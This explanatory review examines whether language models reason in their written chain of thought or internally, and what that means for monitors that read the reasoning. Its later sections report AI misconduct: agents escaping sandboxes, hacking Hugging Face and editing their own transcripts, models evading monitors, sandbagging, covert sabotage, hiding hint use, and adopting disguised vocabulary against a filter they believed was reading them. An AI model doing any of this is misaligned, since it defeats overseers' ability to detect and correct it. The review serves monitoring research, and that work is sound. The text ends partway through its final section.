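The control token helps show whether the model still carries out the procedure or has only learned to give better answers. When Veselka left the token out of the prompt, scores fell by 3.8 points for the Qwen model and 2.1 for the Mistral model. He concludes that the token switches on a compressed version of the page search. That is a reasonable reading, but a model that saw the token in 95% of its training examples might also do worse without it simply because the prompt is unfamiliar. The Qwen model also wrote longer responses than a version trained only on the answers (250 tokens compared with 140), so some of its work may still have been in the text. The Mistral model wrote slightly shorter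 responses than its answer-only version, which makes it the clearer example of reasoning moving out of the text.

This task is probably easier to internalise than most. A network can rate many pages at once, because the rating of one page doesn't depend on another's. It can do much less of a long calculation at once, because each step needs the result of the one before.

### Passing activations forward instead of words

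Coconut, the 2024 method that feeds final activations back into the network, removes the words but keeps the sequence of steps. As Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) describe it in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, the network reads the question and produces a list of numbers *z*₁, then reads the question and *z*₁ to produce *z*₂, and so on for a fixed number of steps before it writes the answer. During training, these lists replace the written steps in stages.

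Each list can hold more information than a token can. After "37 × 48 =", an ordinary model has to pick one way of splitting the problem, while a latent model can carry several possibilities into the next step. Coconut usually takes fewer latent steps than a written solution has tokens, but it still takes them one after another.

#### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, repeats some of its layers before it produces each token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes per token.

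Some designs let the number of loops vary. One model with 3.5 billion parameters has two ordinary layers at the start, two at the end and four in between that it can repeat. With eight loops it is 36 layers deep (2 + 8 × 4 + 2), and with 64 loops it is 260 layers deep. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose a number later. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, improved little after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematical word problems and programming kept improving. In other experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but didn't help a network store more facts.

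Looped models still write tokens and can produce a chain of thought, so looping adds to written reasoning and doesn't have to replace it. Writing tokens also keeps their opaque serial depth well below that of a long Coconut run.

Astra may be a looped model. The technology publication The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI's public statements would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. Either way, a computation graph at most twice as deep as GPT-4's doesn't seem deep enough to explain Astra's results without chain of thought unless the model also uses its layers better.

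The "full-bandwidth" transformer, which Raschka also covers, gives some direct evidence that architecture can shorten the text a model writes. Each new pass receives both the last token and the final activations that produced it. A version with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems, with equal or better accuracy. But the difference in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect.

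#### Memory blocks

Aichberger and Hochreiter replace step-by-step generation with a fixed number of memory blocks placed after the question. Each block consists of two special tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The tokens are the same for every problem, so the network can process all of them in a single pass. The tokens' activations depend on the question and can store intermediate results.

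Training begins with written solutions. After each block, the network has to predict the next written step, but it can't see any of the earlier written steps. With the three-line solution to 37 × 48, it would have to predict "37 × 8 = 296" after one block, "1480 + 296 = 1776" after two, and the answer after three. It can do this reliably only by working out the intermediate results within the blocks. The quantity that training minimises is

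−Σₜ *λ*ₜ log *p*(step *t* + 1 | question, blocks 1 to *t*)

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct next step, and the weights *λ*ₜ fall from 1 to 0 during training, starting with the earliest steps. In a second stage, the researchers discard the written steps and train the network to give the final answer after every block, with more weight on the later ones.

Memory blocks are essentially filler tokens that the network is trained to use, so they too add hardly any serial depth. They should therefore work best on problems whose longest chain of steps already fits within the network's layers.

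#### How latent reasoning compares with written steps

Aichberger and Hochreiter tested their method on GSM8K and GSM-Hard, a version with more difficult numbers, using models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 families. They report that memory blocks matched or beat both written chains of thought and earlier latent methods. The written reasoning came from small networks trained on short solutions to grade-school problems, so the results provide little evidence about how latent reasoning would compare with a model that writes thousands of tokens, tries several approaches and corrects itself.

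More latent reasoning isn't always better. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and two related methods in GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These methods normally run for a preset number of latent steps. When the researchers made the models answer after each step, the models often reached a right answer partway through and then switched to a wrong one.

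Researchers traced the internal reasoning steps of a Coconut model as it solved logic puzzles. In the early steps, the model considered possibilities further and further along the chain of deductions. It then mostly compared possibilities it had already found. In the last steps, it shifted support between candidate answers, overturning right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

They also interrupted the early steps by making the model convert its activations into a single token before continuing. This considerably delayed its progress towards the right answer, while disturbing the activations by a similar amount did not. The token probably forced the model to favour one possibility too soon. This supports the idea that latent steps carry information that a single token would lose.

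To stop at a better time, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much improvement was still to come. If *G*ⱼ is the expected accuracy of an answer after latent step *j*, and the preset limit is *K* steps, the remaining progress after step *t* is

Ω*ₜ* = max(*G*₁, …, *G*_K) − max(*G*₁, …, *G*ₜ)

Suppose accuracy after six successive steps is 20%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 76% and 72%. After the second step, 30 points of progress remain. After the fourth, none remains, and the last two steps lower accuracy by 8 points. In a real model, future accuracy isn't known during the run, so the small network has to estimate Ω from the activations so far.

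On MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, stopping early in this way raised the accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut from 71.7% to 78.9%. A stronger combination of model and method gained much less, from 97.2% to 98.3%. Latent reasoning therefore seems able to lead a model away from a right answer, as written reasoning can. Stopping early also saved up to 29% of the latent computation across all the settings.

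### Making each pass do less

Some researchers want to do the opposite and move more reasoning into the text. If the network had less computation for each token, it would have to write more to solve the same problem. A group of safety researchers proposed this approach in *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning* (November 2025). Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues tested a first version in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (2026).

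The second half of "walkie-talkie" is easy to predict after the first, but an ordinary network still runs every layer to produce it. Through training, the network can learn to use the spare computation to prepare for later tokens, and none of that preparation has to appear in the text.

The researchers added a small unit at every fifth layer that gives the probability of stopping there. When the network stops, the activations skip the remaining layers and go straight to the final stage that chooses a token. The first round of training teaches the network when it can stop without changing what it would have written. The second uses reinforcement learning with the reward

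*R* = *R*_task − *λ* × (average exit layer) − *β* × (change from the original model's predictions)

A larger *λ* puts more pressure on the network to stop early, and *β* keeps its writing close to what it was before.

In Qwen3-4B, the share of layers used per token fell from 98% to about 95% on average, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy on questions about what characters in a story know or believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. But training also rewarded correct answers, so the model might have improved as much without pressure to stop early. Each score came from only 60 questions, so a single run's score has a standard error of about 6 points.

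A 5% reduction leaves nearly all of the internal computation in place, and most of the reduction came from routinely skipping the last layer. Pavlova and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and did not test whether the model's text became a better guide to its reasoning. Stronger pressure to use fewer layers would probably show more, but it would also make the model less accurate or its text longer.

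*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models to write more informative chains of thought without restricting the network. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. When a model's written reasoning had become less revealing, for example through compression, the training restored much of what readers could learn from it. It also helped with models whose reasoning hadn't deteriorated. But the forward passes keep their full depth, so the training does more about Astra's reduced propensity to write its reasoning down than about its reduced need to do so.

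## Whether the written steps cause the answer

A model may need to write to solve a problem and still write many steps that don't affect its answer. For example, a model that can't compute 37 × 48 without writing might solve it in three lines and then write ten more to check the result. The whole improvement would count as a text gain in the two-by-two table, even though the answer would be the same without the ten lines of checking.

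To find out which steps in a chain of thought affect the answer, researchers have to interfere with it. They can cut it short, corrupt a step, reword it, or overwrite the activations it produces. They can also try to read the answer from the activations before it appears in the text.

### Answers that come before the text ends

The simplest test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. If the answer is the same as after the full text, the model could have reached it without the remaining steps. However, forcing an early answer may produce one that the model would have revised if it had continued.

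A probe can predict a model's answer from its activations without interrupting its reasoning. Researchers at Harvard and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compared three ways of predicting the final choice of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model answer immediately, applied a probe to its activations, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict the answer from the text alone. Probes that used one token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that combine activations from all the tokens so far. For R1, these averaged 88% accuracy. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the original probes were probably not computing the answers themselves.

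On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test knowledge, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, well before Gemini could predict which option the model would choose. In 215 of 522 responses from R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe strongly favoured option B before R1 had written anything, yet R1 went through all four options three times.

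On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Goodfire measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved as the text went on. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, respectively.

Part of the early gap comes from the instructions. Gemini had to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option, and it was not allowed to solve the question, while the probe could use everything R1 had computed while reading the question. Some evidence also suggests that R1's expressions of doubt reflect actual uncertainty. R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often per step in the 215 confident responses as in the others.

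Even when a probe can find an answer, the model may not have settled on it. The model can give the right answer early and a wrong one later. In his arithmetic experiments, Dalton counted a model as committed only from the point after which every answer it was forced to give was correct. By this stricter standard, models usually committed near the end of their working.

### Problems the model can't answer at once

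If a model can answer a question without written reasoning, it is not very surprising that it can also answer early in its chain of thought. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded such cases by keeping only responses where the model was wrong without written reasoning and the full text greatly raised its confidence in the correct answer. They then cut each chain of thought after every sentence and forced the model to answer at each cut.

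Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary:

*i*\* = the sentence *i* for which *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁ is largest

where *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence after *i* sentences. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the set of problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

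Early commitment therefore also occurs on problems the model can't answer at once, but it happens partway through the text. If Gemma writes 1,000 tokens, it may settle on its answer after about 200, and without those 200 it would get the problem wrong. Goodfire found that early commitment depended mainly on question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that it depended more on the model. These findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the problems easiest for each model.

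They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they changed numbers up to the boundary and deleted the text after it, and in the other they changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
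|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The steps before the boundary clearly matter more. But the comparison is uneven, because when the researchers changed the later text, the model still had an intact solution before it. Even so, heavy changes to the later text altered 28% of the answers, so the model was still using it.

The method also makes checking look less useful than it is. If a check exposes a mistake and the model changes its answer, the largest jump towards the final answer will usually come after the check, so the method counts the check as useful reasoning. The text after the boundary therefore consists largely of checks that found nothing wrong. These checks don't change the answer, but a model that never checked would miss the mistakes that other checks catch. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's solutions averaged 688 tokens when it had first been confident of a different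 answer and 306 when it hadn't.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary and stop the model there. With a cautious setting, gpt-oss-20b kept 98% of its accuracy on MATH-500 while using 26% fewer reasoning tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while token use fell by only 6%, probably because the probe sometimes stopped the model too soon.

### Corrupting a step

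If a step matters, making it wrong should change the answer, or at least make the model less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 100 examples from each of three tasks: GSM8K, nested brackets, and logic problems with made-up rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". In a GSM8K solution, for instance, they changed 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. They then deleted everything after the changed step and measured

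loss = (*M*₀ − *M*₁) / |*M*₀| × 100

where *M* is the model's margin of preference for the correct answer over the best alternative, before (*M*₀) and after (*M*₁) the corruption. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%.

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96% for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61% for Gemma 2 9B. On the logic problems, Gemma's loss was −52%, so corrupting its reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer. Gemma solved 99% of those problems, apparently without relying on the steps.

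Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their detailed results are less consistent. The peak came as early as step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on GSM8K. On the logic problems, it came at the last step for two of the three models, so there were no later steps in which influence could decline. They also acknowledge that a low loss can mean that the earlier steps were already enough, rather than that the model ignored the step.

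#### When the model can keep writing

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that had led to right answers, corrupted one step, removed the steps after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| | | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
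| Gemma 2 9B | normal accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| | wrong after corruption | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | normal accuracy | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| | wrong after corruption | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | normal accuracy | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| | wrong after corruption | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, a corrupted step did more damage on tasks the model found harder. The type of corruption differed between GSM8K and the other tasks, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma's error rate was 64.5% when Jia and Mu changed numbers in the same way on a harder arithmetic task. Gemma's BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because the scoring had counted some right answers as wrong. In a random sample that people checked, the rate was 24%, still above the 15% for MMLU.

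Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that written reasoning is mostly decorative on easy problems, because a model that continues writing after a step is corrupted can work out that step again in its new text. Wang and Reid's models, which had to answer immediately, became less accurate on GSM8K when one step was wrong.

A right answer after a corrupted step can therefore mean that the model didn't need the step or that it corrected the error. Jia and Mu had another model sort the recoveries into silent ones and explicit corrections. It classified between 4% and 89% of them as silent, depending on how its instructions were worded. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained on a reasoning model's text, recovered far more often than the other two, despite lower normal accuracy on most of the tasks. This may be because it has had more practice at checking.

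#### Repairs that don't appear in the reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a simple mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning. In one case, the mistake led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the final reply gave the correct answer, $18. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text recovered this way on 55–78% of GSM8K problems, and corrected the mistake within their reasoning less than 6% of the time. They might have solved the problem again in the final reply, but some still recovered when the researchers hid the question from them at that stage.

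The models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. Phan and colleagues' figures imply that when a model's ordinary reasoning on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5–11% of the time. An inserted mistake is probably easier to detect because it appears in a problem the model can often solve. Corruption tests may therefore understate how much models normally depend on their text.

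#### Steps that duplicate each other

Corrupting one step at a time can also fail to show that a step matters if another step provides the same information. If a model works out 1480 + 296 = 1776 and then 1850 − 74 = 1776, it can still get 1776 from one line when the other is corrupted. Both lines would appear to have no effect on the answer, although the model needs at least one of them.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

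score = ½ × (|effect with intact steps| + |effect with changed steps|)

where the effect is how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes when the step itself is corrupted. On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open models, scored 0.005 or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%.

These shares probably include some useful steps. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so a step like 37 × 40 = 1480 could score near zero if the model can't yet finish the problem, even though a later step depends on 1480. Deleting steps gives stronger evidence that some are unnecessary. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

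### Overwriting the activations

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change what the network computes from it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each model with and without a chain of thought. They then copied activations from the run without reasoning over those of the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how much less probable the reference answer became. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of other tokens. The score for a layer is

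score = max(0, *D*_text − *D*_other) / (*D*_text + *D*_other)

where each *D* is the fall in the answer's log-probability. If the falls are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The researchers set it to 0 when both falls are tiny.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, Phi-4-mini-reasoning had an average score of 0.082 across all layers, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special reasoning training, averaged 0.007. Qwen3-4B averaged zero. In most models, the effect came from a few layers, and on GSM8K it was generally larger for problems that needed more calculation.

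A model that scores zero may still have used its reasoning. As the researchers note, attention may have copied the useful information from the reasoning tokens to other tokens in a lower layer. Overwriting the reasoning tokens in a higher layer would then have no effect. StrategyQA is also a weak test, since written reasoning tends to help less with commonsense questions than with mathematics. The published figures for two of the models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, are identical in every column, which suggests a mistake.

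### Three measures and the models trained to fail them

A single test can't distinguish the different ways in which written reasoning can mislead. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine three:

| Measure | What happens to the reasoning | Healthy result | Problem it should detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The researchers remove it | The answer becomes less probable | The model had its answer before it started reasoning |
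| Paraphrasability | Another model rewords it | Little change | The wording contains a code |
| Substantivity | Reasoning about an unrelated task replaces it | The answer becomes less probable | The model reasons internally while writing something irrelevant |

If *p* is the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning and *q* is the probability after the change, necessity and substantivity are both

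(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so it is negative when rewording makes the answer less probable. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91, and if the probability doesn't change, necessity is 0. But the formula exaggerates small changes near certainty. A fall from 99% to 90% gives 0.83, while a fall from 50% to 5% gives 0.62. This exaggeration matters less when researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself, as Liu and colleagues do.

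To check whether the measures work, the researchers trained three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, each to have one of the problems. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model could solve at least 92% of the time with reasoning but at most 18% of the time without it. One version received the answer with the question and learned to write reasoning that led to it. Another learned to reason in a code that replaced numbers and important words. The third learned to write about a different kind of puzzle before giving the right answer.

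During training, each measure generally moved away from its healthy value in the version it was meant to detect. The paraphrasing signal sometimes faded later in training, and the versions that wrote in code or about other puzzles had trouble staying accurate.

These cases were fairly easy to detect. When the researchers removed the first version's reasoning, its prompt still contained the answer, so the model could copy the answer from there. The substantivity test gave the third version irrelevant text much like what it had learned to write. If a model developed one of these problems during ordinary training, the signs might be much weaker.

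Paraphrasing tests can also give false positives. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that changes in style alone can make it harder for models to recover and reach the right answer, so a model that does worse after paraphrasing may only be reacting to an unfamiliar style.

### Text left over from training

Reinforcement learning can leave a model writing text that no longer serves a purpose. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that lost their function during evolution. When a response earns a reward, training makes the whole response more probable, including parts that didn't help. If a model's right answers usually come after a long review of the options, the model will learn to write the review even if it could have answered without one.

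Text that once helped can also become unnecessary. Early in training, a model may get the right answer only when it writes out a certain step. Later, it may learn to do that step internally. Writing the step then no longer increases the reward, but it isn't penalized either, so the model may keep writing it.

The post's main evidence comes from a model trained to approve or reject loan applications. Training rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants, and it wrote out its reasoning before each decision. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time with this reasoning. When the researcher Andy Arditi made it decide without writing any reasoning first, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision.

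The post concludes that the network can usually do the computation without the text, and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. But there are only two possible decisions, and if guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. Some of the text may have been useful, and this test can't separate its contribution from the effect of the unfamiliar format.

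The same experiments suggest how training affects what a model mentions. Across the rules tested, training tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if doing so was correlated with correct answers at the start, and less often if it wasn't. For example, mentioning income tended to lead to the right decision when the hidden rule was to approve applicants with positive net income, but to the wrong one when the rule was to approve those with negative net income, because the model would treat a high income as a good sign.

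One reader objected that vestigial reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised long responses, which DeepSeek-R1's training did not. The author agreed that a penalty would probably work, but advised against it because it could teach models to pack their reasoning into fewer, less readable tokens. In the loan task, the penalty might leave no written reasoning, since the network could learn to make the decision in a single forward pass.

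## What the split means for oversight that reads the reasoning

Some developers use chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated systems, usually language models, that read another model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or investigate. How much a monitor can detect depends partly on how much of the computation is in the text. The chain of thought may reveal nothing about how a model made a decision if the model can make it in a single forward pass, as the loan model mostly could. At least part of the work is there to read when the decision takes many written steps.

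A monitor might have prevented one serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor it uses now, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents wrote enough about what they were doing for a reader to notice.

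METR found that the agents had also researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful alterations. A monitor therefore needs a copy of the reasoning that the model can't edit.

### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning might reveal harmful plans, partly because models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. For example, models that exploit flaws in their training often write something like "Let's hack" first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar case, in which Mythos 5 got round a network restriction after writing that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls."

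The other reason is necessity, which doesn't rely on the model's habits. If a harmful plan needs more steps in a row than the network's layers allow, the model can't carry it out without writing some of it down. The argument has three premises:

1. The harm needs more reasoning than the model can do without writing.
2. A reader can understand what the model writes.
3. Training hasn't taught the model to write something else where the harmful reasoning would be.

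Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, think the models of mid-2025 satisfied a weaker version of this. On hard enough tasks, those models had to use the chain of thought as working memory, and people could understand the text by default. Korbak and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a monitor will catch anything, because the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

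### Harm that takes little reasoning

Stealing a model's weights without anyone noticing probably takes a lot of planning. But an agent with access to a company's payments could send money to the wrong account in one step. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and they expect that more of them won't as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

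Planted-hint tests show that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence that needs little computation. Researchers take a multiple-choice question the model has already answered and add a hint favouring a different option, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models often switched without mentioning the hint.

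Anthropic left tests of this kind out of its assessment of Mythos 5 because they had affected recent Claude models too little to be informative. But other researchers repeated the hint test in 2026 on thirty models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and every model still followed some hints. The models followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones but mentioned the correct ones less often.

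This has a partly innocent explanation. A correct hint counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When the researchers removed every question that a model had answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint, the typical gap in how often models acknowledged the two kinds of hint shrank from 34 points to 19. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow incorrect hints and rarely mentioned them, but the researchers could see only summaries of those models' reasoning. The models may have mentioned the hints more often in the full text.

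This is consistent with the argument from necessity, because a model can notice a suggested letter and choose it within a single pass. But it means a monitor can't rely on the text to reveal a bias, a wish to please the user or a suspicion that the task is a test.

Sabotage can also require little written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to complete harmful side tasks while doing ordinary tasks. The model could often do both without a chain of thought, although its attacks were then often less subtle. Against a weak monitor that read only its actions, it completed over 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor's AUROC was below 60%. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless run, so 50% is no better than guessing. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some attacks.

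The institute concluded that Mythos 5 was better than earlier Claude models at this kind of sabotage. In Anthropic's own tests, it was worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at completing side tasks covertly. The company attributes the conflicting results mainly to different tasks and monitors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports similar problems with GPT-6 Astra. When testers pushed the model to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is limited reassurance, because Astra can already solve, without writing out its reasoning, about half of the competition problems that take people half an hour.

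### Text that a reader can't follow

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning behind the answer). It proposes having any capable language model score both, using a standard prompt. A chain of thought can be easy to follow but leave out the real reason for the answer, or include the full reasoning but be too garbled to read.

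Mythos 5 sometimes had the second problem during training. Anthropic used other Claude models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from its reinforcement learning, and the most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task. The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of the model's long attempts at the puzzle started in ordinary language and gradually switched to strings of card symbols, hyphens, skull emojis and invented terms, with an occasional German swear word.

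The published excerpt still names cards and piles, so it looks more like extremely compressed reasoning than a secret code. But few people could check it for anything suspicious. In these tasks the model usually returned to normal language shortly before replying or using a tool, so a monitor that read only the end of the reasoning might miss a problem.

Such extreme cases were rare outside training. More often, Mythos 5's reasoning was dense, clipped and full of jargon. In one audit, the model used a Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence. Anthropic's automated audit rated its reasoning as clearly less legible than that of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not find that it was more misleading than that of Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8.

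An AI monitor may be able to follow text that people can't, a possibility that *A Pragmatic Way* suggests for future research. Developers could also train a second model to translate the reasoning, but they would need to know whether the translation was accurate.

A text gain can come from text that people can't read. If Mythos 5 can't solve the card puzzle without writing its strings of symbols, the whole benefit of those strings counts as a text gain.

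### What training can teach a model to leave out

Reasoning training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model that writes about cheating and still earns a high reward isn't trained to write something more innocent. This is why Korbak and colleagues trust the reasoning text more than a model's replies, which developers train to look helpful and harmless.

Developers can lose this advantage by grading the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. They can also lose it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the reply, so training the reply to look good may change both. If developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, the cheating that remains from one training run to the next may be the kind the monitor doesn't detect.

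Technical errors led Anthropic to grade Mythos 5's reasoning in a small fraction of training episodes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models but no harder than Mythos Preview. This comparison can't show how much the accidental grading contributed, because the models also differ in many other ways.

A model might also change what it writes because it believes someone is reading. During Anthropic's internal use, several copies of Mythos 5 solving mathematics problems in the same workspace began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly assumed that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models generally have trouble changing how they reason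 in text when told to, though newer models such as Astra are better at it.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

Even if each premise holds only partly, a monitor may still work well enough to be useful, and researchers can measure this directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

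- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can find the reason for the change in behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask whether a monitor can predict it.

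OpenAI's charts show a score called G-mean². Its standard form multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

In almost every test, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Extra thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Most of the reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user. This fits the hint tests, since agreeing with someone takes little reasoning.

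Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. After a model had answered, OpenAI could get more reasoning to read by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had done "something sketchy". This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions was more informative than the replies themselves.

More reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, which rose at first and then stayed about the same in two large training runs at OpenAI. However, OpenAI points out that two runs can't rule out problems with much more training. Six months later, Anthropic's card puzzle showed that such problems can arise. It also qualifies the finding about length. Longer text usually gives a monitor more evidence, but only while the monitor can read it, and Mythos 5's text became illegible in its longest attempts.

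Results for newer models are mixed. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models on OpenAI's process tests, which measure how often a model's reasoning mentions a known solution path when its answer is right. Those tests use ordinary mathematics and physics problems, which give the model no incentive to hide its reasoning. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's "across most output token lengths", according to the system card passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the decline, since a monitor also learns less from its text at a given length.

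### If the gain is in the text, in the network or in both

Suppose researchers test an old model and three possible successors on sabotage tasks that require some planning. All three successors do equally well when they can write out their reasoning.

| | No-CoT success | With written steps | Text gain | Internal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 30% | | |
| Gain mostly in text | 10% | 80% | 45 points | 5 points |
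| Mixed gain | 30% | 80% | 25 points | 25 points |
| Gain mostly internal | 50% | 80% | 5 points | 45 points |

#### Mostly in text

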